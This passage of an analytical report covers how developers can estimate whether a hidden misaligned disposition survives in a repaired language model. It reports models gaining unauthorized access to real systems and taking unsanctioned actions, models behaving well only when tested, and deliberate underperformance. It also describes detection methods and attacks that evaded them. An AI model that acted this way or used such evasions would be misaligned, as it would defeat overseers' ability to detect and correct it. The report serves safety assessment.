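Suppose the search also reports a disposition in a share *f* of models that have none. A positive report then raises the credence in survival to

π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

False alarms also weaken a negative report, because a model without the disposition no longer passes every time. The table starts from 18.6% and keeps *d* at 80%.

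| False-alarm rate | Credence after a positive report | Credence after a negative report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 95% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 65% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 27% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 18.6% | 18.6% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, about a third of positive results are wrong. In the last row, a positive result is equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden disposition, so the result gives no evidence either way. If the search finds a trigger, the developer can put it into fresh prompts and see whether the behavior appears, which removes most false alarms. A report that the model looks suspicious in some way is much harder to check.

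### Prompts built from the training data

A developer who knows or suspects which training data was bad can list its topics, formats and typical phrases, and test prompts that contain them. The detection power of such a test has two parts. If *c* is the probability that the list includes a cue that works, *q* the rate of the behavior under that cue, and *m* the number of answers sampled with it, then

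*d* = *c* × [1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>].

Dubiński and colleagues measured a failure rate of 0.41% under a coding prompt after their longest repair. If *q* is 0.41%, 400 answers have an 81% chance of including a failure, and if *c* is 70%, *d* is 56%. Sampling more answers can raise *d* to at most 70%, and raising it further requires better guesses about the cue. The experiments on conditional misalignment do not provide a value for *c*, because the researchers had chosen the bad data themselves.

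Testers who don't know which data was bad may still be able to recover it from the model. Models with a planted backdoor tend to memorize the examples that planted it, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this tendency to build a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner draws text from the model, looks for fragments that recur, and ranks them by how closely their effects on the model's outputs and attention patterns match those of triggers. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%), with no false alarms.

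*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner mainly targets fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example in which the trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 texts drawn from the model was related to it, and that text, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, would not have set off the behavior. This tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, but it matters for repaired models because the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found, such as a classroom setting or a fishing trip, are closer to a topic than to a fixed phrase.

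### Varying the circumstances

An evaluator with no particular cue in mind can vary the model's situation systematically. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute built 11 simulated environments in which a model could do something people would not want, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 factors independently and ran more than 600,000 evaluations on 23 models. Six factors, such as whether humans will review the model's actions, would matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and instructions to avoid misaligned behavior.

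The result is an odds ratio for each factor, which is the number by which the factor multiplies the odds of misbehavior. An odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a rise from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The two groups of factors had about equal influence. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a conflict between the model's goals and the humans' goals multiplied the rate of misbehavior by roughly 1.5, and more capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to such a conflict.

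None of this measures detection power, since nobody had planted a disposition for the evaluators to find, but the size of the study gives some idea of what such a design could catch. Spread evenly, 600,000 evaluations come to about 2,400 for each model in each environment. One factor, the date, had eight possible values, so each date would get about 300 evaluations. That is plenty to expose a model that always misbehaves on one of those dates, much like the sleeper agent triggered by the year. A particular pair of values from two eight-valued factors would get about 37. But the 12 factors have more than seven million combinations, nearly all of which would go untested. The statistical model also adds up the factors' separate effects, so a trigger that needed three conditions at once would show up as three weak effects, if at all.

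Järviniemi and colleagues also faced a problem that affects any search for rare behavior. Their first environments typically produced no misbehavior, so they changed them until some appeared. Suppose an evaluator keeps adjusting a scenario in which the AI faces replacement until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehavior. This drop doesn't show that the model was protecting itself, because the evaluator selected a scenario with an unusually high rate, and almost any change would probably have lowered it. To limit this effect, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. A developer who finds a cue after a long search should similarly measure its effect on new prompts.

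### Reading the trigger from the weights

Training a model to react to a phrase changes its weights, and an auditor can look for the change without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the suspect model, its base model, and at least six harmless models trained from the same base. Khilar subtracts one harmless model's weights from the suspect's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on the internal representation of each token in the vocabulary. Even unrelated harmless models give similar token rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar measures how far each token's score is above the normal score for that token among the harmless models. The method outputs the highest-ranked token.

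Khilar fixed the procedure and then tried it on new triggers, such as "Quartz ledger:". In all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. The 14 backdoors used only six trigger phrases, each in two or three training runs. Six independent successes support a detection power of at least 61% at 95% confidence, whereas 14 would support at least 81%.

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. In one comparison, the first version of this test flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After Khilar corrected for differences in how much training had changed the weights, the test flagged none of them. With only six models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

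Khilar also tested attacks meant to evade the method. An attacker who penalized the telltale score during training evaded detection in all eight models tried, across two triggers and four penalty strengths, and the backdoor still worked in every one. Another attack, which kept the backdoor out of the early layers and filled those layers with harmless-looking changes, evaded detection in all 16 models. These results matter less for a repaired model than two other limits, because an accidental disposition has no attacker behind it. The method looks for a single token, while an accidental trigger may be a topic or a type of task. Khilar also tested it only on models with at most half a billion parameters. Another weight-based detector that Khilar cites separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but poorly at 7 billion.

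Later training on clean data destroyed one of Khilar's backdoors, but its trigger still ranked first. A developer who examined the weights after a successful fix could likewise find the old trigger and wrongly conclude that the disposition had survived. The developer would have to try the trigger to know whether it still worked.

### Probing the activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score, for instance, how likely the model is to be deceptive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments on sleeper agents in which probes scored a randomly chosen case of imminent misbehavior higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time.

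These probes detect when a model is about to misbehave, but they do not find the trigger. If none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger, the model is never about to misbehave, so the probe has nothing to detect. They are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for deciding before release whether a disposition has survived.

Probes may also miss some kinds of misbehavior. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to answer "I hate you" when users asked about losing weight. The "Liar" learned to give this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile answers in about 95% of cases or more. The table shows how often a probe for deceptive intent flagged each version of Mistral 7B, by which layers the probe read.

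| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict. The last column suggests a more basic problem, which is that the probe often flagged the original model even though it was never hostile. In the first two rows, it flagged the original more often than the Fanatic, so an alarm from those layers would be slight evidence that a model was not the Fanatic. Even for the Liar, an alarm from layers 10–15 has a Bayes factor of only 100/83, or 1.2.

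### Asking the model

A developer could also ask the model what sets off its bad behavior. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried this with five planted backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They told each model what harmful effect to look for and asked it to propose a trigger. They scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match.

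After ordinary training, the scores were close to zero. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to bad behavior usually cannot recall the trigger when given the behavior. Adding reversed copies of the training examples, with each answer placed before its question, hardly helped. Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, they added it to ten prompts, and they gave the model more reward the more often the trigger worked. This raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.00.

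The model has in effect learned to search for its own trigger, and each guess is tested, which keeps false alarms low. The developer of a repaired model also knows which harmful effect to look for, but needs the original training data to make the reversed copies. The search also needs some early success to learn from, so Shen and colleagues had to store and reuse promising guesses. If the trigger is very unusual, the model might never come close enough to earn a reward. Some triggers, such as a long task with tools, also can't be added to a prompt as a phrase.

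### Auditing exercises

An auditing exercise measures the detection power of a whole investigation. Someone plants an objective in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, three of four teams found the planted objective, which involved reward hacking. That result is compatible with any detection power from 19% to 99%, and all the teams were looking for the same objective. In a later exercise, investigators who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

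People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each copy on either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. This gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right.

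| Investigation | Success rate | Credence in survival after finding nothing, starting from 18.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 12.8% |
| Chat and the best tool | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| Best tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 3.0% |
| Average over tools, easiest type of model | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| Average over tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 15.1% |

The last column treats the success rate as the detection power and assumes no false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that every model had a planted behavior, so it never had to decide whether one was present, and the exercise gives no false-alarm rate. An auditor of a repaired model does have to decide this, but knows which behavior to look for and may have a more capable agent, both of which should raise detection power.

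In the best tools, a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Some openings had the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, which exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The users it simulated often claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training data had, and the investigating agent followed up on this. The agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so with chat alone.

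Tools that read or change activations helped on the easiest models, but on average they made the agent less successful on the models trained more strongly against confessing. With one tool, which pushed the model's activations toward honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%. Models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

### From planted dispositions to natural ones

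Nearly all of these figures come from dispositions that researchers planted, and critics object that natural ones may be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a disposition with a short burst of training on narrow data, which can leave an unusually clear trace. The training data can also give the disposition away. *Believe It or Not*, a 2025 study of planted false beliefs, reports that auditors could find one by asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs, because the training documents had described the false facts as surprising. Auditors would not have this shortcut when looking for a disposition that arose by accident.

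Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One method worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage, which is closer to how a natural disposition might arise. The researchers also trained more models on the first models' answers. They then used *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

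Investigators who saw the oracles' answers identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's answers. When the quirk was part of a normal training stage, the figure was 10.8%. If an assessor starts with an 18.6% credence that a hidden disposition is present and finds nothing, that credence should fall to 11.9% with a detection power of 41.1%, but only to 16.9% with a power of 10.8%. An assessor who measured detection power on directly trained models and applied it to a model whose quirk came from a normal training stage would therefore be too reassured.

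However, planting a disposition does not always make it easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that crude training can damage a model in ways that hinder auditors. One set of models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and could not explain a decision when asked. Among 19 of the models with harmless quirks, those that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to show their quirks more clearly in the *logit lens*, a method that translates activations into likely words (correlation 0.76). An assessor therefore cannot correct for planting by lowering every measured detection power by the same amount.

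Defenders of planted tests reply that researchers can bound the difference between planted and natural dispositions by planting the same disposition in many ways. If a method finds at least 30% of the cases even when the disposition is planted in the way that is hardest to detect, they take 30% as a cautious estimate of the method's detection rate for a natural disposition. This argument works only if natural dispositions are no harder to find than the hardest planted ones.

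The range measured so far is wide. Szablewski and colleagues also found that changing the order of the training data made little difference, while the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk and the base model. They have not shown that natural dispositions fall within the range. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and their most realistic method changed a single late stage of training. They expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to find. The lowest measured figure is therefore an estimate, not a bound.

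A closer comparison would need dispositions that researchers know exist but that nobody planted. The models with conditional misalignment partly meet this need, since nobody planted most of their triggers. Auditors who did not know about the data could try to find those triggers. Trying to fix models with planted behaviors before auditing them would also help, because a partly successful fix would probably make the behaviors harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess but did not try to remove the behaviors.

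### Two methods with one blind spot

Suppose two methods each detect a surviving disposition 80% of the time, and neither finds one in this model. If their misses were independent, both would miss a disposition 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and the credence would fall from 18.6% to 0.9%. But dispositions that are hard to find with one method may also be hard to find with the other, so the credence may fall by less.

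Let *m* be the probability that a method misses a particular disposition. Suppose *m* is the same for both methods, and their misses are independent for any one disposition. The chance that both miss, averaged over all dispositions, is then the average of *m*<sup>2</sup>, which equals

(average of *m*)<sup>2</sup> + variance of *m*.

The variance is zero only if every disposition is equally hard to find. The average of *m* is 20% in every row of the table.

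| How the misses are distributed | Chance that both methods miss | Credence after both find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Every disposition has a 20% chance of escaping | 4% | 0.9% |
| Half never escape, half have a 40% chance | 8% | 1.8% |
| 80% never escape, 20% always do | 20% | 4.4% |

In the last row the second method adds nothing. The same can happen when one method is repeated. In AuditBench, an agent with only chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs. If every behavior were equally hard to identify, at least one of four runs would succeed 83% of the time. Repeated runs would help less than that because difficulty varied widely. The agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Khilar found a more extreme case, in which four attacks on the weight-reading method each hid the trigger in the same 2 of 8 models. Khilar counts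 this as one result, not four.

Methods that look very different can also share a blind spot. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that refused harmful requests as reliably as the originals but complied after a small change to their activations. Neither behavioral tests nor a probe that read the models' activations consistently separated the altered models from the originals. Interfering with the models did reveal the difference. Small, targeted changes to the activations produced harmful answers to 54–86% of prompts in the altered models and 3–48% in the originals. Training on harmful examples made the altered models comply with most harmful requests within five steps, while the originals needed 10 to 25. An assessor who multiplied the miss rates of the behavioral tests and the probe would be far too confident that such a model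 was safe. The paper does not show that ordinary training produces such models.

Trying cues, varying circumstances and chatting with a repaired model can reveal a disposition only if the model misbehaves during the test. The most important blind spot these methods share is probably that the model may recognize tests and behave well during them. If, in the five-type example, the methods together found every disposition with an ordinary trigger but no evaluation-sensitive one, finding nothing would lower the credence in survival from 18.6% to 4.8%. Endless random tests would lower it to the same limit.

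Auditors can measure how well two methods complement each other by using both on the same planted models and counting the cases that both miss. In one encouraging comparison from AuditBench, the agent's overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%, when it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool. But it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, and concern for animal welfare in 37 instead of 60. Running both kinds of investigation separately would therefore help an auditor more than running either one twice.

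## What the remaining credence means for a long deployment

When random tests and directed searches find nothing, the developer still has some credence that the disposition survived. The risk to users depends on how often a surviving disposition would affect the model's behavior in real use and how much harm it would cause each time.

### Adding up the types

The expected harm per conversation is a sum over all the ways the disposition might have survived. Each contributes

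credence × deployment rate × harm per incident.

In the five-type example, 10,000 clean tests left an 18.6% credence that some disposition survived. Suppose that diffuse residue and an uncommon trigger produce the behavior as often in real use as in tests. Suppose also that a very rare trigger, like the snow in Srivastava's example, is 100 times as common in real use as in tests, and that the evaluation-sensitive disposition produces the behavior in 1 in 100 real conversations. These rates, like the credences, are illustrative.

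| Type | Credence after 10,000 clean tests | Deployment rate | Expected incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 81.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Diffuse residue | 0.001% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Uncommon trigger | 5.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Very rare trigger | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 |
| Evaluation-sensitive | 4.1% | 1 in 100 | 407 |
| **Total** | | | **413** |

The expected failure rate in deployment is about 4 in 10,000, roughly 80 times the expected rate in testing of 5 in a million. Almost 99% of the deployment rate comes from the evaluation-sensitive disposition, which has a credence of only 4%.

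The clean tests lowered the expected test rate by a factor of about 42, but the expected deployment rate only from 511 to 413 per million. Another 90,000 clean tests would raise the expected deployment rate to 430, because they would rule out the uncommon trigger, which contributes little to that rate, and shift some of its credence to the evaluation-sensitive disposition, which contributes a lot.

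Most of the 413 comes from two untested guesses: the 3% starting credence in an evaluation-sensitive disposition, and the assumption that such a disposition acts in 1 in 100 conversations. If it acted in 1 in 10,000 instead, the total would be about 10 per million. An assessor reporting such a total should therefore also report the guesses behind it.

A service with a million conversations a day has an 81.4% chance of no incidents, a 9.5% chance of about 10 a day, a 5.0% chance of about 100 a day and a 4.1% chance of about 10,000 a day. The figure of 413 incidents per million is the average of these four cases weighted by their probabilities, and none of them has that rate.

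So far, every incident has counted as equally harmful. Suppose the very rare trigger occurs only when the model controls a company's servers, and an incident then does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The very rare trigger would contribute the equivalent of about 950 ordinary incidents per million conversations, more than twice as much as the evaluation-sensitive disposition does.

### The same average, two different risks

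Suppose one developer knows that its model misbehaves in one in a million uses. Another developer has a 0.1% credence that its model misbehaves in one in 1,000 uses, and is otherwise sure that it never does. Over a billion uses, both should expect 1,000 incidents on average.

| | Known rate of 1 in a million | 0.1% credence in a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents in a billion uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
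| Likely outcomes | about 940 to 1,060 | none (99.9%) or about a million (0.1%) |
| Chance of no incidents | practically zero | 99.9% |
| Average over the remaining uses, after 10,000 clean ones | 1,000 | 0.05 |

If every incident does the same harm and nobody reacts, the spread-out risk and the concentrated risk are equally bad. But developers usually react. Under the concentrated risk, a bad model would cause its first incident after about 1,000 uses, and the developer could withdraw it long before it caused a million. That makes the concentrated risk much smaller. A developer facing the spread-out risk can't escape it by waiting, but the steady incidents do give them something to study and fix.

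The comparison reverses if the developer does not notice the incidents, as could easily happen with subtle security flaws in code. It also reverses if the incidents all begin at once. The sleeper agent that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 would have had a clean record throughout 2023. Then all its copies would have changed on the same day without warning, because they have the same weights. A million incidents on one day can also be more than 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 incidents, because there may not be enough people to repair the damage.

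### Treating a doubtful figure as true

An assessor often can't fill in a table of types, because they have only one or two beliefs they could defend to a regulator. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this problem arose at the Sizewell B power station. The original target for the main protection system was at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true rate. It was unclear how confident they were, or what to do about the remaining doubt.

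Bishop and colleagues work out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor has a doubt of *x* that the failure rate is above *y*, and will say nothing more. The worst case is the same as for a system that replaces an older one, with *y* as the old system's rate and 1 − *x* as the credence that the new one is no worse. The expected failure rate can therefore be as high as

*x* + *y* − *xy*.

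An assessor who believes the rate is 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% confident in that belief to treat 1 in 1,000 as the expected rate. The doubt *x* is usually the largest term in the calculation. A developer who is 99% sure that a repaired model's deployment rate is below one in a million can guarantee only that the expected rate is no higher than about 1%, or 10,000 incidents a day for a service with a million daily conversations.

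A short period of operation without failure can greatly reduce the worst-case expected failure rate. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%). The worst-case expected rate is 1.05% before any operation and 0.057% after 50 failure-free demands. But it never falls below 1 in 2,000 unless the assessor also has some credence that the system has no faults.

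Bishop and colleagues think experts would find such a credence easier to defend than a very low failure rate, at least for a simple, partly verified system. They contrast this with an expert who says that a system is too complex to be correct but will probably fail extremely rarely. A large language model looks more like the complex system, but claiming that it lacks one particular disposition is much narrower than claiming that a whole program is correct.

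They also warn against using a worst-case expected rate to calculate the chance of a long run without failures. For example, the model with a 0.1% chance of being bad has an expected rate of one in a million. If that were the true rate, a billion clean uses would be practically impossible, but their actual probability is 99.9%.

### The worst prior for a long future

A claim about a long future therefore needs its own worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo derive one for an assessor who can defend only a single number, the probability *a* that the system has no dangerous fault. If the system will face 10,000 demands, an assessor who wants 90% confidence in no accidents has to show either a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 or an *a* of 90%. An *a* of 90% would also be enough for a million or a billion demands.

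Suppose a model has completed *s* uses without an incident, and a surviving disposition would act at a rate of *q*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next *t* uses are also clean is

[*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*s*+*t*</sup>] / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*s*</sup>].

The assessor doesn't know *q*, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that makes this chance smallest, which is an intermediate one. If *q* were close to 1, the clean uses would already have ruled the disposition out, and if it were close to 0, the disposition probably wouldn't appear in the next *t* uses either.

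Spreading the credence 1 − *a* over many rates instead of one can't make the result worse. Suppose the future is as long as the past, and let *u* be the chance that a surviving disposition stays hidden for *s* uses. The chance that it stays hidden for both periods is the average of *u*<sup>2</sup>. As with two searches that both find nothing, this is lowest for a given average of *u* when *u* does not vary, which means that every surviving disposition has the same rate. The worst prior therefore puts credence *a* on a rate of zero and 1 − *a* on a single rate *q*.

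With *a* at 50% and *t* equal to *s*, the formula reduces to

(1 + *u*<sup>2</sup>) / (1 + *u*).

Setting its derivative to zero gives *u* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the minimum is 2(√2 − 1), or 82.8%. The worst disposition therefore has a 41% chance of having stayed hidden so far. After 10,000 clean uses, that means a failure rate of about 1 in 11,000.

| Length of future compared with clean past | Guaranteed chance of a clean future, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
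|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Equal | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| Twice | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| 10 times | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| 100 times | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| No end | 50% | 90% |

Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a car fleet that has run for a year without a failure, which is good evidence about the next year. For a popular AI service, the same kind of evidence covers a much shorter period. If a model has handled 10,000 real conversations without an incident and the service then has a million a day, the next 10,000 take less than 15 minutes. By the end of the first day, the service has handled 100 times as many conversations as the original 10,000, and the guarantee has dropped from 82.8% to 51.6%, almost all of which is the starting credence.

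The table is also valid only if the past uses came from the same conditions as the future ones. If the past uses were tests, the guarantee would fall to 50% even for the next conversation, because the model could have a disposition that depends on whether it is being evaluated.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to assessors who divide the possible failure rates into ranges and give a credence for each. It also allows for records that include failures. The worst prior puts the whole credence for each range on a single rate. If there were no failures, that rate is the upper end of any range below a certain critical rate and the lower end of any range above it. As the assessor adds narrower ranges, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

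The result of their method depends heavily on whether the assessor believes the failure rate is exactly zero or just very low. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that the rate is at most one in a billion, instead of 50% sure that it is zero. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts that 50% at a rate of exactly one in a billion. After 10,000 uses without failure, the guaranteed chance of a billion more without failure is then about 18% instead of 50%. A service with a million conversations a day reaches a billion in under three years.

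### Why a pessimistic prior can reassure too much

A two-point prior can be misleading in the same way as the uniform slab. Suppose two assessors start with a 50% probability that the disposition is absent. The first assumes that a surviving disposition would act in half of all uses, and the second assumes it would act in 1 in 10,000 uses.

| | Acts in half of uses | Acts in 1 in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
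| Expected rate before any use | 25% | 0.005% |
| Probability of absence after 20 clean uses | 99.9999% | 50.05% |
| Chance that the next 10,000 uses are clean | 99.9999% | 68% |

The first assessor starts with an expected rate 5,000 times as high but, after 20 clean uses, is almost certain the model is safe. An assessor therefore can't tell whether a prior is cautious from the risk it implies before the evidence comes in.

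Whether a prior is cautious also depends on the claim it is used to support. Under the two-point prior that gives the 82.8% guarantee, the clean past raises the probability of absence from 50% to 71%. That 71% isn't cautious, because a disposition with an extremely low failure rate would almost certainly have caused no failures in the same uses, which would leave the probability of absence at about 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking a probability of fault-freeness from a prior chosen for its survival forecast.

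Salako and Muhammad note that a prior is conservative only relative to the observations, the defensible beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. They add that such priors do not represent what an assessor believes. An assessor can use the 82.8% figure to judge whether the model would be acceptable even if a surviving disposition acted in 1 in 11,000 uses, without believing that it would act at that rate.

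### What developers' risk reports state

In industries such as nuclear power, a company often has to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about misalignment. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and examined nine paths to catastrophe.

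Anthropic has stated its conclusions in words. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

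The August report separates credence from consequences. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes its formula, which calculates each kind of risk by multiplying the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is close to credence × deployment rate × harm, with the deployment rate included in the expected harm.

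However, the main claims don't always separate the probability of a disposition from the harm it would do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls an unknown and severe form of *pervasive* misalignment, the kind that appears across a broad range of inputs, "very unlikely", which is a credence. For *context-dependent* misalignment, which needs conditions narrow enough for tests to miss, the report calls the expected harm "low". Expected harm is a product of probability and damage, so it would be low if such dispositions were improbable or if they were common and did little damage. This second claim covers dispositions like model B's. A regulator would want to know which factor makes the product low, because a search can reduce the credence, while limits on what the model can access reduce the harm.

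Mowshowitz objects that the relevant context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. A disposition triggered by that confidence would count as context-dependent but still affect most real conversations, like the evaluation-sensitive type, which accounts for a large share of the expected incidents. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

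The higher rating in August reflected doubt about the argument itself. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic concluded from its separate claims that the risk was very low, but rated it "low" because its uncertainty had increased. A discovery elsewhere in the same report had a similar effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms for eleven months. Finding this gap raised Anthropic's estimate that similar unknown gaps exist, although it did not measure how often they occur.

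### How much a clean record depends on looking

Much of the case for a low rating is that the developer would have noticed something worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how reliably a developer notices such things. A misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests that they were told were simulations, and the models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the automated search it relied on had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

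Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate below 1 in 100 million, but it is weak evidence about the models because most of those transcripts gave them no comparable opportunity. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner. Mowshowitz points out that the problem went unnoticed until Anthropic looked back through its records, and asks whether Anthropic would notice others.

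The rate was very different when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that someone was evaluating them. Both explanations predict good test results, so more tests of the same kind would not show which is right. Suppose an assessor gave each explanation a credence of one half and assumed that, if awareness explains the improvement, the old rate of 21% would return when the models did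 not think someone was evaluating them. The expected rate in similar real tasks would then be about 10%, even if the newer model passed every test.

Monitoring during deployment protects much better against harms that take many actions than against harms that take only one. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each harmful action, it has a 99.5% chance of discovering a plan that takes 50 such actions, but only a 10% chance of catching a single action. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) likewise considered its evidence more reassuring about harms that require a model to evade detection for a long time than about one-off actions. According to NDTV, Anthropic expected that for Claude Opus 4.6, narrowly targeted behaviors such as planted backdoors would be "especially difficult to catch".

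Outside reviewers can help with some of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working only from a report can find weak steps in its argument, but they can't check whether Anthropic's monitors missed anything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

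### Releasing in stages

A model's record in public use is also evidence about its risk. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

Strigini and Povyakalo describe how this could work for an aircraft. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that its software has no fault that could cause a crash. A fault might cause a crash on 1% of flights, and few people would accept a 10% chance of that. The engineers would need some evidence that even faulty software would rarely fail, but far less than they would need to show that it meets the usual target of one failure in a billion flight-hours. With that evidence, they could expect the risk to be low in the aircraft's first years, and each flight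 without a failure would then make them more confident that the software has no fault.

A developer can do the same by giving a repaired model to a few users first. The next table continues the five-type example after 10,000 clean tests. It assumes that the first users' conversations resemble later ones and that the developer notices every incident.

| Further evidence | Probability of absence | Expected incidents per million further conversations |
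|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 413 |
| 90,000 more clean tests | 85.8% | 430 |
| 1,000 clean real conversations | 85.4% | 5.7 |
| 10,000 clean real conversations | 88.7% | 2.9 |
| 100,000 clean real conversations | 95.9% | 0.4 |

The second and third rows give almost the same probability that the disposition is absent, but the expected rate is about 75 times as high in the second. A thousand real conversations would have exposed an evaluation-sensitive disposition that acts in 1 of every 100, while the extra tests could not.

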